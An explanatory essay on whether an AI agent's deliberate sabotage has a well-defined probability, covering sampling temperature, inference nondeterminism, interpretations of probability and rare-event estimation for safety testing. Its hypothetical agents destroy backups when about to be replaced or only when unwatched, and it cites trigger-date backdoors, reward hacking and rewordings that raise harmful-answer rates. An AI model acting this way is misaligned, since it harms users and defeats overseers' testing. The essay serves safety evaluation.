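# Does a deliberate choice by a fixed AI policy have a well-defined probability?

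## What a fixed AI policy is and what a probability can be

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model, a neural network that predicts text, carry out tasks. The model reads a request, writes an action such as a shell command or an email, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. Developers and regulators would like to put a number on how likely such an agent is to do something catastrophic, for example, that it will sabotage a task with probability below one in a million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with perhaps a billion people running agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures.

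It is less clear what would make the claim true. Engineers also assign failure probabilities to valves and aircraft parts, but those fail because they crack or wear out. An agent could also fail by choosing to, if sabotage served one of its goals. The probability might then describe how often agents of this kind sabotage tasks, a tendency in each run, or how confident the assessors are. For a fair coin all three are one half, so people rarely need to say which they mean. For a language model they do, because its operator can switch off the randomness, and the three may then differ.

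### How a language model acts

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers then freeze them. A frozen model takes in a context, which is all the text so far: instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier actions. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, then

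p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator picks. Software called a decoder draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0, and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At 0.5 the probability of a denial drops to about 0.0008, and at 2 it rises to about 0.079. The weights and context are the same throughout, but a denial is about a hundred times more likely at a temperature of 2 than at 0.5, so a probability for an agent's choice means little unless the temperature is stated.

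Most actions take more than one token. The sequence of tokens is a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. Several trajectories can carry out the same action, so the probability of the action is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose a toy agent looks after a company's files and always writes exactly three tokens: a verb, a target and a mode. The mode "force" carries out the command, while "test" only rehearses it. Sabotage means destroying the backups. For the first token the model gives "copy" 0.90, "delete" 0.08 and "overwrite" 0.02, and the dangerous branches continue like this:

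| Trajectory | Token probabilities | Product | Destroys the backups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete, backups, force | 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.25 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| delete, backups, test | 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.75 | 0.0006 | No |
| overwrite, backups, force | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.75 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| overwrite, backups, test | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.25 | 0.0001 | No |
| all others | | 0.9988 | No |

The probability of sabotage is 0.0002 + 0.0003 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, even though each token leading to it has a probability of at least one in 100. An inspector who looked only for the word "delete" would miss more than half of the risk.

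Yang and colleagues define the probability of a rare event in the same way, for one fixed input and over all the outputs the model could produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a similar quantity the "elicitation probability" of a query. They sampled queries repeatedly and found that many that seem harmless after one try have a small chance of producing the bad behaviour.

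Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model. Even GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and so about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens. Researchers estimate the sum instead. They can run the model many times and count, but an event with probability μ turns up on average only once in 1/μ runs. They can also use importance sampling, drawing outputs from an altered model that produces the event more often, then dividing each output's weight by the factor by which the alteration changed its probability. Yang and colleagues used this method to estimate probabilities as low as 10^−9 for events whose true probabilities they could check independently. Their models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

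An agent's trajectory also contains material the model did not write, such as the contents of a file, a web page or an error message. To get the probability of the whole run, one has to hold that material fixed or multiply in its probability.

### What "fixed" covers

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for acting. A fixed AI policy is a model with frozen weights, fixed sampling settings and fixed surrounding software, which together map each input to a probability distribution over actions. The surrounding software includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), the tools, and the parser that turns text into actions. The distribution for a given input stays the same, but the action can differ from one run to the next.

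Further training clearly produces a different policy, because it changes the weights. A new tool changes the set of possible actions. If the agent could not move money last month, last month's distribution has no probability for theft. Editing the system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it changes the context of every run, which could change every probability.

Memory is harder to handle, because an agent that keeps notes between sessions may receive the same request on Monday and Tuesday but have Monday's notes in its context on Tuesday. Hydari and Iqbal do not class the second model call as a repeat under the same conditions. One fix is to count the notes as part of the input, so that the weights and the rule for writing notes stay fixed while the notes vary. But the agent's inputs then depend on its own past actions, and one bad note could affect a thousand later runs, so those runs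 cannot be treated as independent draws.

### Temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At exactly zero, software simply picks that token every time. In a fixed environment, each input then leads to one trajectory, so any action has probability 0 or 1 given that input. The toy agent always begins with "copy", so its chance of sabotage on this input drops from one in 2,000 to zero. On an input where "delete" scored slightly higher than the alternatives at each step that matters, sabotage would be certain.

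Sampling at a higher temperature can be just as repeatable, because the decoder gets its randomness from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal describe the decoder's output as a draw from a distribution when the seed is not fixed, and as a deterministic function of its inputs once the seed and everything else are fixed. The figure of one in 2,000 applies to an agent whose seed nobody has specified.

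In practice, servers return varying outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 runs. From the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

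The texts differed because computers round when they add, so the order of addition slightly changes a sum. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which changes with traffic. When the researchers used routines whose order of addition does not depend on that number, all 1,000 texts matched.

The differences can affect actions as well as wording. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report in *BlockLock* that two of 188 function-calling queries produced a different function call when only the shape of the batch changed. They also found variation with a single request in the batch, on an Nvidia H100 chip with its default attention routine. Thinking Machines had described the model's computation as repeatable for an identical batch, but this seems to be true only for some routines. In one run, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of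 two tokens and changed the rest of the output.

A fixed policy on a shared server is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, an error that lowers one token's score by 0.125 cuts that token's odds by about 12 per cent, which hardly matters when estimating a one-in-a-million probability. At temperature zero, the same error can change another token's probability from 0 to 1.

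### Slips and deliberate choices

Accidental and purposeful sabotage can look identical from outside. The toy agent might delete the backups because it has mistaken them for old logs, or because an engineer could use them to undo something the agent is trying to bring about. As a working definition, a deliberate choice is an action that a system takes because its own processing represents the action as serving a goal. The system must represent what the action will achieve, and that representation must help cause the action. If an engineer altered the agent's internal state so that deletion no longer registered as useful, the agent would stop deleting the backups.

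This definition does not require consciousness. A chess program meets it when it gives up its queen because its search has found a forced mate.

The sum over trajectories counts every output that destroys the backups, whether it came from a slip or a deliberate choice. In principle one could split the sum, because the weights, context and tokens together determine the internal computation, so there is a fact (perhaps a blurry one) about whether a given trajectory involved a goal. In practice nobody can sort the trajectories reliably. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) states that the understanding of model internals is at too early a stage for rigorous safety evaluation, and that practically all useful assessments are based on behaviour. A measured sabotage rate will therefore usually include both slips and choices. Whether an action chosen for reasons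 can have a probability at all is a separate dispute.

### Three readings of probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes physical probability, which belongs to things in the world whatever anyone thinks, from a person's degree of confidence. Rival accounts define physical probability as a frequency or as a tendency. The Feynman experiment is a convenient test case for all these interpretations.

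On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in some class in which the event occurs. Eight runs in 1,000 gave "New York City", so for that class of runs the probability is 0.008. The claim about sabotage would mean that fewer than one in a million runs in some stated population contain sabotage. Frequencies are easy to check in principle, but in a small class they can take only a few values. If a developer retires an agent after 1,000 runs, its sabotage frequency is either zero or at least one in a thousand. Some frequentists therefore appeal to the frequency that would emerge if the runs went on forever, which nobody can observe. A single run has no frequency of its own. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for one person. By his reasoning, the probability that the agent will sabotage the task it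 starts tomorrow has no meaning either.

Karl Popper wanted probabilities for single cases, such as the decay of one radium atom. In 1957 he proposed that a probability is a physical tendency of an experimental set-up, which philosophers call a propensity. His early version was a tendency to produce a long-run frequency; Ronald Giere, and later Popper, attached the tendency to the single case. Popper located it in the whole arrangement, the coin together with the toss. This matters for software because the tendency depends on what the set-up includes. The toy agent has a one in 2,000 tendency to destroy the backups on each run if the seed is left open, but a tendency of 0 or 1 if the seed is part of the set-up. In the Feynman experiment, the batch size has the same role as the seed. Critics object that "propensity" is an empty label, like explaining that opium causes sleep by its "dormitive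 virtue". I think the objection has less force for a language model than for a coin, because the softmax computes each token's tendency as an explicit number.

AI safety writers use the word "propensity" more loosely. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do, and cite the EU's code of practice for AI as one source of the idea. They score 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3, but a score on that scale is not a probability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies the word to "the tendencies of models to exhibit particular behaviours", and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) to unsafe tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching. An evaluator who reports a "sabotage propensity" may simply be reporting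 the frequency of sabotage in tests.

A degree of belief is a probability that measures how confident someone is in a claim, given their evidence. Bruno de Finetti tied it to betting. Your degree of belief in an event is p if you would regard p as the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. People whose prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, which is the standard argument that rational degrees of belief obey those rules. Degrees of belief apply to single cases, including ones that are already settled. Someone could be 0.8 per cent confident that the next Feynman text will mention "New York City" while knowing that the batch size has already determined whether it will. Two assessors with different evidence can also assign different probabilities for the same agent without either being wrong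 about it. Known tendencies still constrain belief, under a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle: if you know that a coin has a 0.32 chance of landing heads, and know nothing else that bears on the toss, you should be 0.32 confident of heads. An assessor who accepts the claim about sabotage would think a dollar too much for a ticket that pays a million dollars if the agent sabotages its task, even when the agent runs at temperature zero and its next action is already settled.

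## Three meanings of a one-in-a-million failure rate

A single figure for the chance that an agent will sabotage its next task is an average over three unknowns: what the trained model would do in each situation, which task arrives, and which tokens the decoder draws. As a formula:

P(failure) = Σ_d b(d) Σ_x q(x) s_d(x)

In the formula, s_d(x) is the chance that one run on input x ends in failure if the model has disposition d. For the toy agent that looked after a company's files, summing over trajectories gave one in 2,000. Sampling randomness enters the formula through this term, so at temperature zero s_d(x) can only be 0 or 1. The term q(x) is the share of all tasks that consist of input x, so it depends on who uses the agent and for what. The term b(d) is the assessors' degree of belief that the model has disposition d. A disposition is a complete account of what the model would do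 on every input, including inputs that nobody will ever send. The weights determine the model's disposition, but nobody can read it from them, so the assessors spread their confidence over candidates, and the values of b(d) add up to 1.

The inner part, Σ_x q(x) s_d(x), is the failure rate the model would have if d were its true disposition. Calling this rate f_d shortens the formula to P(failure) = Σ_d b(d) f_d, an average of the possible failure rates weighted by belief. Both versions assume that the stream of tasks doesn't depend on the disposition. This assumption fails if, for example, attackers discover a weakness and start sending inputs that exploit it.

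### Three agents with the same number

Suppose a developer has three agents for the file-keeping job, and failure means destroying the backups. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying them on any task, depending on which tokens the decoder draws. Model B destroys them whenever the files show that the company is about to replace the agent, which is true of one task in a million, and never otherwise. Model C has learned to destroy them either on every task or never. Nobody has run it yet, and the assessors think there is a one-in-a-million chance that it destroys them every time.

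| Model | Belief in the bad disposition | Share of inputs affected | Chance of failure on those inputs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| B | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million |
| C | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 1 in a million |

Any of the three could involve a deliberate choice. Model B's failures look the most purposeful, but Model A's decoder might, once in a million runs, sample the opening words of a plan in which deleting the backups serves some goal. The rest of the run might then follow from those words.

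Over a billion tasks, each agent has an expected 1,000 failures. Model A would destroy about 1,000 sets of backups, scattered among the customers. The standard deviation is about 32, so the count would fall between roughly 940 and 1,060 about 95% of the time. A customer who lost backups on Monday would be no more likely than any other customer to lose them on Tuesday.

Model B would also destroy about 1,000 sets of backups, with the same spread, provided the tasks arrive independently. The counts would be too similar to tell the models apart, but we could do so from a list of the affected customers, because all of Model B's would have been replacing their agents. If one of them restored its files and ran the same task again, it would lose them again. Anyone who worked out the pattern could cause failures by planting a line about a replacement in other companies' files, or prevent them by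 giving such tasks to a person. Neither would work with Model A, because its failures follow no such pattern. Model B's failure rate also depends on how many of its customers are replacing their agents. If ten times as many did so in a year, it would destroy about 10,000 sets of backups.

Model C would destroy either none or a billion, so the expected number, 1,000, cannot occur. The standard deviation is about a million. The probability that all billion tasks end safely is 0.999999 for Model C and about 10^−434 for Models A and B.

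Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation on a smaller scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A model that receives a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, produces one harmful output a day on average. Their formula also puts the probability of at least one harmful output in a day at roughly 1, which is too high. If the queries are independent, that probability is about 0.63, because some days have more than one harmful output and about 37 per cent have none. For Model C, the probability is one in a million, although the average is still one harmful output a day.

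The three agents come apart as soon as one asks about two runs instead of one:

| Model | Chance that both runs fail, unrelated tasks | Chance that both runs fail, same task twice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion |
| B | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| C | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

### What a tester would see

Suppose a tester runs one prompt ten million times. Model A would fail about ten times. Model B would almost certainly never fail, since the prompt has only a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a failure, and a billion more runs of the same prompt would not help. The first run would reveal Model C's disposition, and the other 9,999,999 would add no information.

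If the tester instead runs ten million different prompts once each, drawn in the proportions q(x), Models A and B would each fail about ten times. Rerunning the failed prompts would distinguish the models, because Model A would almost certainly pass and Model B would fail every time. Testing new prompts is therefore useful for both models, while repeating an old prompt can reveal new failures only in Model A.

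Model C is easy to test only because its two candidate dispositions are extreme, so one clean run rules out the one that always destroys the backups. If the bad disposition were instead to destroy them only when nobody seemed to be checking, an agent that had it could pass ten million test runs.

Angell and colleagues ran the one-prompt test on real models. They gave 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people out of their banking details, to five models trained to refuse them. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 runs per request at a temperature of 1, it answered 74.0 per cent harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B had the same score on the single run at temperature zero but a different risk over repeated runs, reaching 63.9 per cent. Some of the increase in both models may come from the change of temperature,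 but the share of requests answered harmfully kept growing as the researchers added runs.

Neither is a pure Model A, because the chance of failure also varies with the input. The same researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to trick anyone. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in ten million chance of answering harmfully. When asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it had a 28 per cent chance. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so it overstates the usual effect. Nobody could check the smaller figure by counting, but repeated sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. For a model like this, an average failure rate of one in a million could come from a great many inputs with almost no risk and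 a few with high risk.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) vary the prompts instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies estimates f_d, the inner sum. But one reply per conversation is not enough to tell how much of the rate comes from the inputs and how much from sampling.

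Their largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in an earlier model. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute this mainly to differences between the test environment and live use, and much less to a change in the conversations. In effect, they had measured a slightly different policy from the one released.

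Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, remove the sampling layer by running every model at temperature zero, so the probability of the bad behaviour (endless or repetitive output) comes only from the random choice of prompt. They describe this probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together. Because they made the prompts by using a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text, they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Across 12 models, the estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model, much as Model B's failure rate would change if it had different customers.

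Developers already worry about agents that resemble Models B and C. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AIs that adopt bad goals only in some contexts, perhaps on inputs that arise only in real use, so that testing before release finds nothing. Consistent misalignment, which the essay treats separately, is closer to Model C's bad candidate. The essay argues that the likeliest near-term route to consistent misalignment is for bad goals to spread during deployment. An agent might therefore start out like Model B and end up like Model C's bad candidate, and if the bad goals spread through its own notes, q(x) is no longer fixed.

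### Variation in the world and lack of knowledge

Engineers separated these kinds of uncertainty long before language models existed. They call variation in the world aleatory uncertainty, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces "aleatory" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer.

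They work through an example of a structure whose strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and whose load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails when the load exceeds the strength, which has a probability of about 0.0027. But engineers estimate those four figures from limited data. If the true average strength were 45, the same formula would give about 0.010, nearly four times as much. The failure probability is therefore a function of parameters that nobody knows exactly, just as f_d is a function of the disposition. One method they discuss uses an outer layer for belief about the parameters and a separate inner layer for random variation.

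*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reserves "probability" for degrees of belief and uses "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, even imagined ones. To give a degree of belief a definite meaning, Kaplan and Garrick imagine someone about to draw a coupon blindfold from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. That person's confidence that the number will be 632 or less is a probability of 0.632. By this standard, Model C's assessors are as confident in "always" as they would be of drawing one particular coupon from a basket of a million.

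Kaplan and Garrick then ask two questions about a coin. The first is how likely heads is on the next toss, and the answer is a number. The second is what share of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads, and the answer is a curve showing how confident someone is in each possible share. They call this second format "probability of frequency". The average of the curve answers the first question, but the average alone does not determine the curve.

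For Model A, the curve is a single spike at a failure rate of one in a million. For Model C, it has two spikes, one at a rate of 0 with probability 0.999999 and one at a rate of 1 with probability 0.000001. Both curves average one in a million. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a small chance of great damage with a large chance of small damage. They want analysts to report families of curves.

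The format is also useful for less extreme cases. Suppose the assessors are 99 per cent confident that an agent fails once in ten million runs on every task, and 1 per cent confident that it fails half the time on one task in 10,000. The overall probability of failure is 0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.00005, or about six in ten million. More than four-fifths of this comes from the disposition to which the assessors give only a 1 per cent chance, and reporting only the total would hide that.

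However, Model B has the same curve as Model A, a single spike at one in a million, because a frequency over all runs combines the effects of the inputs and the sampling. To tell the models apart, an assessor needs another curve that shows how the chance of failure varies from one input to the next. Angell and colleagues' estimates for each request and its rewordings provide a small part of such a curve.

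Kaplan and Garrick also hold that risk is relative to the observer. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake in it, put there by other people. The man would have said that reaching in was no risk at all, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. An engineer who had secretly trained Model C to destroy backups would put the chance that it always does so at 1. The assessors' figure of one in a million correctly describes what they know, but Model C could still go on to fail a billion times.

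Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic also depends on the observer. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The uncertainty about Model C is epistemic, since one test run removes it. The uncertainty about Model A is aleatory for an assessor who treats the decoder's sampling as random, but epistemic for one who can look up the seeds. The uncertainty about Model B is aleatory for someone who knows only that one task in a million involves a replacement, but epistemic for someone who can read tomorrow's queue of tasks.

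Engineers in other fields have run into the same ambiguity. The National Academies, reviewing guidance on earthquake hazards, objected that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analysts select, and questioned whether decision-makers needed it separated from aleatory uncertainty. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, encountered the ambiguity in a simulation that was fully deterministic, as an agent is at temperature zero. They mention a view among risk analysts that the ambiguity is unimportant if it does not affect any insight that matters for a decision.

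It can affect one here, because Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that analysts who model it wrongly may not notice. Looking up the seeds would turn Model A's uncertainty from aleatory into epistemic, but the failures would stay scattered because every run has its own seed. All billion of Model C's runs share a single unknown. Suppose a company gives the same task to two copies of its agent, each guarding a separate set of backups, and multiplies one in a million by itself to get the chance of losing both. The result is right for Model A but too low by a factor of a million for Model C. It is too low by the same factor for Model B, because the files that make one copy destroy its backups make the other do the same.

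## The view that the rate belongs to the model and its inputs

On one view, an AI system's failure rate is a definite figure whether or not anyone has measured it, like the share of prime numbers below a trillion. Once the policy, the inputs and the event that counts as a failure are specified, the rate is settled, and the assessors' opinions affect only how well they estimate it. On this view, the number worth reporting from the formula for P(failure) is f_d for the disposition the model actually has, leaving out b(d), the assessors' belief.

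### The argument from computation

A fixed policy does arithmetic, so every possible output has an exact probability, as the toy agent's outputs did. Developers cap the length of an output, so the number of possible outputs is finite. If a program can decide whether an output is a failure, the chance of failure on an input is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs it flags. Nobody can compute that sum for a real model, but it still has a value. Averaging the chance of failure over inputs, weighted by how often each arrives, gives an exact failure rate.

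The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, puts this in one line. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task as estimating

Pr_{x ~ D} [C(M(x)) = 1]

where D is a distribution over inputs, M is the model, and C is a computable test that returns 1 if the output has the property in question and 0 if not. One example of C is a "catastrophe detector", which could tell whether an action that the model proposes would cause large-scale harm. ARC's experiments use temperature zero, where M gives one output per input, but the formula also covers sampling if x includes the decoder's seed.

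Deliberation does not change this. Suppose the file-keeping agent works out that the backups stand in the way of one of its goals, and deletes them. That reasoning consists of operations on weights and tokens, so it happens inside M. The test C returns 1 for this input, and the input adds its share to the rate. Similarly, a chess program has a reason every time it gives up its queen, and we can still measure the share of games in which it does so. Someone who thinks an action done for reasons has no well-defined probability would have to identify a step in the agent's reasoning that is not part of the computation.

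Even a policy that plans to deceive its testers has a failure rate. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If such a model misbehaves on every input with a 2032 date and on no others, its failure rate is the share of inputs with that date. The rate is zero if all the tasks are dated 2026, and one in a thousand if one task in a thousand is dated 2032.

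### Three million clean runs

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw inputs from D, run the policy on each one and count the failures. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, one run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to show that p is below one in a million can ask how long a clean record would have to be before a policy that fails exactly once in a million runs had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing it:

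(1 − 0.000001)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,995,731

A policy with a higher rate would be even less likely to produce so many clean runs. About three million clean runs therefore rule out every rate of one in a million or more, at 95 per cent confidence.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the general rule is 3/p clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal version of this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to a target rate of one in a billion, which takes three billion runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, solves for the rate instead. After N clean runs, the highest rate compatible with the record is about 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the risk of error the tester accepts. With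 45 clean runs and δ = 0.1, this rate is just under 5 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the test. If testers examined many policies that fail on average at least once in a million runs, no more than one in 20 would pass without a failure. The probability that this particular policy is safe enough also depends on how plausible a dangerous policy was before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

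Three million runs are practical for a chatbot that answers in seconds. For an agent that needs an hour per task, they would take 342 years, or about four months with 1,000 copies working in parallel. If one run fails, the number required rises to about 4.7 million.

Each run also needs its own draw of the input and the seed, and runs are not independent if the agent carries notes between tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives guarantees for agents that get several attempts at a multi-step task, but cautions that these guarantees hold only under modelling assumptions that audits do not test.

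Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's odds between two candidate rates, one twice the other. On the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, a clean result divides the odds of the worse rate by about 14 if the candidates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, but by only about 1.3 if they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of the worse rate if that rate is below about 14 in a million. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore show that common harms are absent, but not that a model meets a target of one in a million.

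### Importance sampling

A tester can manage with far fewer runs by altering the model so that it fails often, and then correcting for the alteration. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces trajectory y, let r(y) be the probability that the altered model produces it, and let C(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if not. Then

P(failure) = Σ_y p(y) C(y) = Σ_y r(y) × [p(y) / r(y)] × C(y)

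The two sums are equal because r(y) cancels. But the second is an average over runs of the altered model, so the tester can draw N of those runs and compute

estimate = (1/N) Σ_i [p(y_i) / r(y_i)] × C(y_i)

Each run is weighted by the ratio p/r, which is small when the alteration has made that run much more likely. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

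The original toy agent destroys the backups once in 2,000 runs. Suppose a tester alters it to begin with "delete" 40 per cent of the time and "overwrite" 40 per cent of the time, and then to pick the backups as its target half the time. The tester leaves the probabilities of the last token unchanged.

| Trajectory | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete, backups, force | 0.0002 | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.004 |
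| overwrite, backups, force | 0.0003 | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.002 |

In 100 runs of the altered agent, the tester should see about five forced deletions and 15 forced overwrites. Suppose the counts are seven and 12. The estimate is (7 × 0.004 + 12 × 0.002) / 100 = 0.00052, close to the true value of 0.0005. The original agent would complete 100 runs without sabotage 95 per cent of the time, and counting its failures would take about 43,000 runs to give an equally precise estimate.

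A badly chosen alteration can produce a wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose it raises the probability of a forced deletion to 0.2 but lowers that of a forced overwrite to one in 100,000. A typical batch of 100 runs would contain about 20 deletions, each with a weight of 0.001, and no overwrites. The estimate would be 0.0002, less than half the true rate. About one batch in a thousand would contain an overwrite, with a weight of 30, and the estimate would jump to 0.3. The average over all batches is correct, but almost every batch gives an estimate that is too low. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and note that the weights in a batch cannot show whether it has covered the failures nobody has observed. A tester looking for sabotage faces the same problem if the agent has a plan that the alteration does not make more likely.

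### Studies that vary the input

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) run small language models with one, two and four layers at temperature zero, so only the inputs are random. They define eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, or the words "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by random tokens in capitals. They count it as a failure when the model chooses one particular next token.

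To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few to measure such rates by counting. Tokens at the bottom of that range appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, and Yang and colleagues criticise the reference rates for this reason.

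Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. They used the model's gradients, which indicate how each input token affects the target's score, to search for inputs that trigger the target. The other two did no such search. They fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values or scores on ordinary inputs, and computed how much of that distribution lay in the region where the target token would win. Importance sampling did best, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach because it could in principle give the rate of a failure even when finding an example is infeasible. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but treating the codes as random gives each one a probability of one in 2^256.

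Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same setting and the same range of rates. They found that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Their own method replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance is the product of nine one-in-ten chances. The method starts from a population of internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, varies them, and raises the threshold for keeping them.

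The new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could win because it tends to overestimate. An assessor who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm might therefore prefer the earlier method, even though it is less accurate.

### Studies that vary the output

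The remaining methods hold the prompt fixed and measure sampling randomness. Angell and colleagues build their altered model by steering, adding a vector to the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the steered model with the original, or let it write only the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from brute-force counting but needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary runs would contain no failures 95 per cent of the time.

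Their lowest estimates have no such check. One is five in a trillion, for a request to Phi-4. Another is exactly zero, for a question to Qwen2.5-7B about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The true figure must be above zero, because the softmax gives every token some probability. For one rewording of the question, the model's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 14 per cent.

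Yang and colleagues reach much rarer events by altering the model's weights. Their training method, published in September 2026, rewards the altered model for a proxy for the failure and penalises it for drifting too far from the original. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive command, the proxy could be the command alone.

Most of their tests used a simpler event, a given token appearing anywhere in the output, because they could work out its true probability independently. In an ordinary run, they added up the model's probability of writing the token next at each step until the token appeared. For events between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, including the computation used for training. The individual estimates are still rough. With 128 runs of GPT-2 per estimate,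 95 per cent of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events.

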